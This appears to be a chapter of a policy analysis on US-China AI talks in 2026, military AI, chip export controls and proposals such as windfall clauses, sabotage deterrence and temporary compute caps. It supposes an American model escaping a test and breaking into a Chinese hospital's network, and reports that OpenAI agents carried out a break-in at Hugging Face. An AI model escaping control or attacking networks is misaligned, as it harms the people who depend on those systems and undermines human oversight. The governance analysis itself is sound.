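When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations led by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). This arrangement gives responsibility for AI to senior officials who can also bargain over tariffs and chips, but a trade dispute could interrupt the safety talks.

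Xi visited Washington later that week, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed to. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits related to AI" |
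| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, a term that usually means AI far more capable than any human. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI". The difference does little harm while the two sides are only exchanging views, but if they agreed to limits on AI, they could dispute whether a rule covered existing models or only much more powerful ones.

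Both texts commit the governments to meet again and to set up the channel. The White House did not say what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Suppose an American model escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. A quick warning could stop China from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack. But it would also reveal that an American company had lost control of its model, so American officials might wait until they were sure China would find out anyway.

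The governments also disagree about what the dialogue should lead to. Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

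### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA, an American broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

The Chinese account is vaguer than Bessent's, and is consistent with it but does not confirm it. Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The article's report of his remarks on AI does not mention the armed forces.

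Even Bessent's version leaves unclear which decisions would require a human. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of target. But he also told CNBC that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. Generals could meet that standard by approving an invasion and leaving every later strike to machines. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the whole operation.

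The weaker promise would change little, since human leaders already decide when to start a war. The stronger one could make an army slower than its enemy. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. In September the United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Both sides would also struggle to verify the stronger promise, because a strike looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it.

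TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. Another reason for caution is that the United States and China did not join the 35 countries that endorsed principles including human responsibility for AI weapons at a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026.

Trump also announced after Shenzhen that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change for Trump, who had said regulation would help China win. But he told Fox News that he would accept "reasonable" rules only if they did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd.

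Neither government had announced a further AI agreement by early December. On 3 December, American officials met the companies that had signed the White House Accord and set deadlines for them to hire auditors and introduce internal controls (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These deadlines do not bind anyone in China. Trump and Xi planned to meet again later that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

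### Why the talks avoid limits on development

The subjects the two governments have taken up are mostly those on which keeping a promise would not put either behind.

| Subject | Result by early December 2026 | Could keeping the promise cost a country its lead? | Could its rival check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Channel agreed | No | Only if it learned of the incident some other way |
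| Testing practice | Exchange expected | Hardly, unless it reveals what a model can do | Partly |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Affirmed in writing in 2024 | No | Hardly |
| Human control of other military AI | Reported by Bessent | Yes, if each strike needs approval | Hardly |
| Limits on development | None | Yes | Partly, by counting chips |

A government has good reason to keep humans in charge of its own nuclear weapons whatever its rival does, so this promise can hold without verification. A limit on AI development would need verification, and it would also raise the problem of relative gains, because a freeze would preserve America's lead. Reporting an accident, by contrast, weakens a country relative to its rival only through what the report reveals.

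A simpler explanation is that the two governments do not think AI is very dangerous. Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good".

The agreements so far don't show which explanation is right, because a government would want them under either one. In the earlier model, where a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, whether a government prefers a joint freeze to building alone depends on its estimate of the risk. The value of an incident channel doesn't depend on that estimate. If the channel cuts the chance of an equally bad accidental war by one percentage point, the government values it about 9% as much as winning.

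It would be more telling if a government proposed limits and the talks then failed over inspections or the balance of power, as the nuclear talks of 1946 did. Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have made such a proposal. Distrust might explain this too, since a government may not make a proposal it expects to fail. But a government alarmed about AI would still have reason to invest heavily in ways to verify limits, and neither has announced a large effort to do so.

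US leaders' desire to win seems to matter as much as their belief that the risk is low. In September Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026)). Trump repeated after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". Officials who believe this could reject limits even if they thought the risk of catastrophe was substantial. These beliefs about winning and risk are enough to explain why the United States has not sought limits, and problems of verification and bargaining have so far had little chance to affect the outcome.

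China's position is harder to interpret. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. But a country that is behind in AI benefits when the leader becomes more cautious, so China has reason to recommend caution whatever it believes. When Amodei proposed slowing down, Chinese leaders and state media accused him of fearmongering.

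### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that complied with the rules, and the government tightened the rules in 2023. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

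In November 2026, the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power without importing the chips.

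Supporters of these controls can argue that, like protecting model weights, they lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety work. This argument depends on the government using that time for safety. So far it has imposed no rule to that end, and Bessent's stated aim is to "stay ahead" (Frudd).

Bessent also said the United States should stay ahead because AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and American laboratories provide the best defence. But OpenAI's own agents carried out the best-known AI-based attack of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face.

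Chinese officials have good reason to think the controls are meant to hold their country back. Three weeks before the original rules, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and certain other technologies. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new restrictions in November. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, said Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent's remarks fit that description fairly well.

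The controls could make an agreement harder or easier to reach, depending on how China expects them to affect a race. In the earlier bargaining example, the follower refused a 60:40 freeze because it expected to draw level by racing. China might expect the same if it trusts its own chip industry. But if the controls convince the follower that a race would leave it with only 30%, or 22 after the costs of racing, it should welcome a freeze at 40. Japan accepted a smaller navy than the United States and Britain in 1922 for a similar reason, because it expected to do worse in a race.

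Bessent says that China is probably "many years behind" in chips, which would make it more like Japan in 1922. But he says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips. That suggests that Chinese leaders expect to catch up eventually, or at least don't want to depend on an adversary that can cut off their supply. Trump conceded after Shenzhen that if the United States doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ).

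Lifting the controls would not necessarily bring an agreement closer either. China would have more chips to catch up with, and the United States would have less to offer in return for limits. Trump's cabinet is divided on this. According to KJZZ, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish.

### Whether China is racing for the most capable AI

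China's published plans put more weight on using AI widely than on racing to develop it, although Americans who argue for racing usually assume that China is racing too. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, sets targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It covers industry, public services and research, and sets no date for building AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A 2017 plan set a goal for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which implies leading in research as well.

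Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has said that its goal is artificial general intelligence. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, described superintelligence as the ultimate aim. American executives say much the same. Such statements help to attract investors and researchers, and they do not show that the Chinese government shares the goal.

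China's policy on openness suggests a focus on adoption. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing uses Chinese companies' freely downloadable models to court other countries. A government that expected the best model to bring lasting dominance would have a strong reason to keep it secret. But openness also suits a country that is behind, because it wins users and makes it harder for the leader to charge high prices, so China might stop publishing its models if it took the lead.

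The lack of H200 orders also suggests that China is not doing everything it can to get ahead. A government that thought the next two years would decide everything would presumably buy every good chip it could. But Bessent is an interested source, and the orders do not include chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

The chip controls make the evidence about China's aims hard to interpret. A country with far less compute than its rival would probably concentrate on efficient models and practical uses even if its leaders badly wanted superintelligence. On balance, the public evidence suggests that wide adoption of AI is the Chinese state's main priority and that several Chinese companies are also trying to reach the frontier, but it doesn't rule out a secret state project.

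Americans would still see China as a threat if it pursued wide adoption of AI. If Ding is right that countries become powerful by spreading a technology through their economies, China could overtake the United States without having the best model. But this strategy would give China less to lose from a limit on the largest training runs, provided that it could still get enough chips to run the models it had. If American leaders wrongly believe that China is racing for superintelligence, they may reject a limit that China would have accepted, much as Americans in the late 1950s armed against Soviet missiles that did not exist.

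## Measures that could make agreement more attractive than racing

A government that expects to gain more by racing than by agreeing will refuse even well-drafted limits on AI. In the threshold model, its choice depends on the risk of catastrophe (p), the damage it would do (D) and the value of winning (W). Evidence of danger could raise the government's estimate of p. Most proposed remedies instead make winning less valuable, penalize AI development, or reduce what a government gives up by holding back.

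### Sharing the winner's gains

Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) finds that such a clause could also make a race safer, because a firm has less to lose if a rival wins and shares the profits.

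They add the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, and each considers its rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range up to twice the cost of total safety. Winning is worth 1 to a firm that keeps the whole prize, and 0.7 if the winner gives it all to causes both firms like. The formulas of Bova and colleagues then give these results:

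| Share of the prize the winner gives away | Risk of disaster | What each firm expects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 14% | 0.62 |
| All | 0% | 0.70 |

Each firm gives up part of the prize but gains more from the lower risk of disaster. In this example, firms would accept a full pledge if they valued a donated prize at least 58% as much as one they won and kept. They would be easier to persuade in a more dangerous race. If each considered losing as bad as a disaster, 29% would be enough.

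Once the firms know who is ahead, a smaller pledge can work. Suppose the leader's advantage is so narrow that it would otherwise choose only 50% safety. If the winner had to give away 59% of the prize, the leader would choose total safety instead. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.82, so it would have no reason to leave the agreement when it learned that it was ahead.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to give away its profits while its rivals keep theirs. The greater difficulty is enforcing it after the race, when the winner would rather keep everything. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that the winner might by then be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. This commitment problem is worst for the largest prizes, which are the ones that make firms race.

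Bova and colleagues also argue that firms can pledge at little expected cost because they think a windfall is unlikely. This argument was more plausible in 2021 than in late 2026, when investors were buying shares in AI companies partly for the chance of enormous profits.

Part of what states stand to gain is military power, which is hard to donate, but sharing could still change their choice too. With W = 1 and D = 9, a state prefers joint restraint when the risk is above 10%. A deal that halved both the winner's gain and the loser's loss would lower that threshold to about 5%.

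Developers could also share discoveries instead of profits. Gan finds that if every developer published its capabilities research immediately, all of them would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. The research would advance everyone's AI equally, so no developer could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research created. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Open publication would also help people who want to misuse AI.

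### Penalties for staying outside

A treaty can put states that refuse to join at a disadvantage. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett compared two environmental treaties that did this very differently.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments phased them out. Members could not trade CFCs, or many products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

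The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels. It set no limits for China or India and no trade penalty for staying out. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew after clearly missing its target. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but as Barrett pointed out, it could avoid this by leaving or by negotiating an easier target for that period.

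Trade restrictions are credible only if members are willing to impose them, since members lose trade too. Members of the CFC treaty had a reason to impose them, because production could otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. The penalty for staying out also grew as more countries joined. Suppose a country saves 4 units by staying out but loses 0.5 units for every member that stops trading with it. It does better to stay out when the treaty has fewer than eight members and to join when it has more than eight.

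| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | A limit on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for outsiders | Trade restrictions | None | Members could withhold chips and market access |
| Help for poorer states | Payments for the cost of complying | Money for some projects, but no limits to comply with | Members could share their AI |
| Substitutes | Affordable for most uses | Expensive or unavailable for many uses | Existing models for many civilian uses, but nothing equal to a better model |

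The Montreal Protocol also addressed an easier problem. The American government estimated that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion, and that cutting CFCs would still bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits if no other country cut them. The United States, the largest user, therefore wanted to act whatever other countries did. No government has published a comparable estimate for slowing AI.

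Withholding chips could push smaller countries to join an agreement, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips. It would work much less well against the United States or China. If one of them stayed out, the other could restrict trade with it, but the United States already restricts chip sales to China, and China has responded by developing its own chips. The restrictions would give China a reason to join only if the United States would lift them once China accepted limits, and the United States has not publicly offered to do so.

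### A cartel for military AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also want to penalise outsiders, but for a different purpose. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to tell from civilian AI. Members would put digital watermarks in military systems, run those systems on separate hardware and networks, and accept audits. Countries that wanted advanced military AI from members would have to follow the same rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports, works in a similar way.

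Companies might join an agreement to keep their customers. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments, which buy a lot of AI, could also insist on certified products.

Watermarking military AI systems would change the value of secrecy more than the value of winning. If rivals could see which systems are military, they would have less reason to suspect every civilian project, and particular weapons would be easier to limit later. But a state could still leave the watermark off a secret weapon, and developers could still lose control of a civilian model with no military use.

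Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel needs two conditions: the first state to reach AGI must not be able to use it to eliminate its rivals, and cheating must bring only a small, brief advantage. A government that races because it expects lasting dominance believes these conditions do not hold. The proposal is therefore better suited to ordinary military competition than to a race for superintelligence.

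### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, assumes that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain lasting dominance through it. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

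*Superintelligence Strategy*'s main example of a project worth sabotaging is one in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. A rival could begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on other targets. Explaining these steps in advance would give the other side chances to back down.

The threat of sabotage lowers the value of building alone. In the threshold model, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, building alone is worth 0.5 more than joint restraint. If sabotage would end the project and leave the state 0.2 worse off than joint restraint, the state should refrain if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above about 71%.

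That result depends on the 0.2. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who object that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. If so, the 0.2 falls to zero, and the state may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the rival keeps going, because it has to spend money on protection and may choose less dangerous methods.

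Critics also doubt that states could tell when to attack. MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to dangerous AI development, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI takes over research gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. Setting the threshold at fully automated research may also leave too little time to respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, since a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that states would struggle to see what their rivals were doing and to identify who had attacked them.

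Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite forecasts that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They argue that attribution matters less because sabotage is meant to stop a project, not to punish an attack.

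The power grid is a weak comparison. Countries have no routine need to attack one, so a rival can easily stay well away from the line. But AI companies have commercial reasons to automate more of their research every month, and would move towards an unclear line even if their government wanted to avoid it.

Sabotage could lead to escalation because its effects are limited. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can restore saved copies of a model and move work to other data centres. If sabotage only delays a project, a state that wants to stop it must threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence creates this danger anyway and that agreed steps would reduce it. They are probably right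 that governments will consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends, which gives rivals a good reason to discuss it in advance but only a weak one to rely on it.

Sabotage also conflicts with security requirements. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) observes that developers would need enough security to stop terrorists from taking their models, but not enough to stop rival states from watching and sabotaging their work. Few governments would deliberately leave their most valuable projects that exposed. MIRI would rather set the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which rivals can see more easily.

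### Spending a lead on caution

A leader can slow down without anyone's consent if it is far enough ahead. In the race model, when everyone knows the size of the lead, the leader chooses total safety only if its lead is at least as large as e, the enmity between the teams. With capabilities ranging up to twice the cost of total safety, such leads occur this often:

| | Losing is half as bad as a disaster | Losing is as bad as a disaster |
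|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 56% of races | 25% |
| Five teams | 24% | 3% |

The lead also has to last as long as the safety work takes. Amodei wants an extra year or two of research, which is longer than his own estimate of the American lead over China, so the United States would probably have too little time even if it used the whole lead for safety. An American company a few months ahead of its domestic competitors has much less time.

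A shorter pause could still help. In his takeoff scenario, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause for safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. By the same formula, a seven-month pause would cut it to a little over 50%, provided nobody else was developing dangerous AI in the meantime. Timing also matters, because three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of his 18-month race. Safety research done before those months makes all of them safer, so a leader that waits until the danger is obvious wastes much of its lead.

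Even if nobody can steal the leader's weights, followers may not slow down when the leader pauses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, but this doesn't imply that they would respond to a pause by pausing too. A follower may see the pause as its best chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues' model has a range in which the leader pauses and the follower races, and in Gan's model, developers slow down only partly when one of them shows restraint. The leader could announce that it will resume if a follower comes within, say, three months of it. This would remove the follower's hope of overtaking if the leader could measure the gap and restart quickly.

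### Fewer competitors or a cautious public project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging competing developers or adding a cautious public one can improve welfare in some circumstances. A merger leaves fewer rivals to beat, and a public developer can consider the harm a disaster would do to citizens as well as its own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing is easier to sustain when developers take account of even some of society's losses.

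But a public project also adds a competitor. Suppose two private firms are equally likely to win, and whichever wins has a 30% risk of causing a disaster. A perfectly safe public developer then enters and wins a third of the races. If its entry makes the private firms hurry, so that their risk rises to 36%, the overall risk still falls to 24%, because they now win only two-thirds of the races. If their risk rises above 45%, the public project increases the overall risk. The project helps less if a losing firm's AI can also cause a catastrophe, because a safe public winner does not make the other firms' AI safer.

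A government could avoid this by taking over the private projects. Barnett and Scher examine a version in which the United States races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse as low, because few people would have access to the technology, but the risks of losing control, war and lasting authoritarian rule as high. These are the judgments of two researchers who favour a halt, but their reasons are sound. A national project removes competition between American companies, but it gives China more reason to race and leaves the government with a technology that no domestic competitor could match.

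A project shared by several countries would address China's fear. Finke considers a version in which the participants jointly decide how fast to proceed, while everyone else remains under limits. This resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 and has the same weaknesses. States would have to create an organisation that could become more powerful than any of them, and any country whose participation was essential could hold out for better terms.

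Whether combining AI developers into one is worth the danger depends on who can restrain the developer that remains. If merging five companies into one cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points but raised the chance of permanent dictatorship by ten, few citizens should want it. Outside evaluators, courts and a legislature with access to the project could reduce the risk of dictatorship, but only if the government could not exclude them by citing national security.

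### Agreements that expire

A state that would never accept a permanent limit may accept one that lasts five years. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI: Objectives and Exit*, Finke designs a temporary agreement around a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. He assumes that China and the members of NATO would sign, and that a few less advanced countries might not.

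The agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering the danger of AI acting on its own, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the governments could not agree on those conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. (START required six.)

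Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began could leave before the outsider was ready. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

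He postpones the choice of conditions because nobody yet knows how to define "safe enough". In one test he describes, outside testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get a model to produce harmful answers in all ten test cases, and none succeeded. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that had used the first test as its trigger would have relaxed the limit too soon. If the treaty instead required a period without accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an accident.

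The expiry date makes the agreement easy to escape. A government that wants to race could reject every proposed condition for five years, refuse an extension and let the agreement lapse.

A more serious problem is that countries can prepare for the agreement's end. Finke's agreement limits training runs but not the number of chips. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, each country would have about 1,000 times as much after five years. Ending the cap would then allow training runs far more dangerous than those it had prevented, unless safety research had advanced as much. Raising the cap in steps, as Finke suggests, would help if everyone still agreed to follow them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds a similar problem with verification, which slows the race during development but makes its last stage, when someone may break out, less stable. A safer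 temporary agreement would also limit chip production.

Finke assumes that governments will fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He reasonably thinks that governments willing to negotiate such limits would probably share that fear. As of late 2026, the United States is not yet willing to negotiate them.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | Can one party start alone? | Does it need verification? | Does it survive a large disagreement about risk? |
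|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | It can pledge alone, but most of the benefit needs its rivals | Of profits, not of AI development | Partly, because it lowers the stakes for everyone |
| Penalties for outsiders | Only if it controls something outsiders need | Yes | Yes, if the penalty exceeds the gain from racing |
| Cartel for military AI | No | Yes, of military systems | Yes, since it does not depend on fear of catastrophe |
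| Threat of sabotage | Yes | No inspections, but very good spying | Yes, if the threat is credible |
| Spending a lead | Yes, if it is ahead | No, but it must know how far ahead it is | Only if the leader is the one that is worried |
| Mergers or a public project | Yes, a government can | Not by foreign inspectors | Only if that government is worried |
| Temporary agreement | No | Yes | Poorly, though a short one asks less of a sceptical government |

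In the earlier example of two states, A puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and B puts it at 5%, so B expects to gain 0.5 by building while A refrains. Halving the stakes through sharing cuts that gain to about 0.03, which still gives B a slight reason to build. A trade penalty of 0.6 would remove B's reason to build even if B still put the risk at 5%.

However, B will probably see such a penalty as an attempt to hold it back, and a threat of sabotage even more so. It may then build its own chips, hide its data centres and value victory more highly. If the penalty raised W from 1 to 2, B would still expect +0.85 from building alone, even after the penalty. A could reduce this danger by offering B something for joining, as the Montreal Protocol did for poorer countries. Giving B access to chips or a share of the profits would reduce A's lead, but A thinks the race is far more dangerous than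 B does and should be willing to give up more to stop it.
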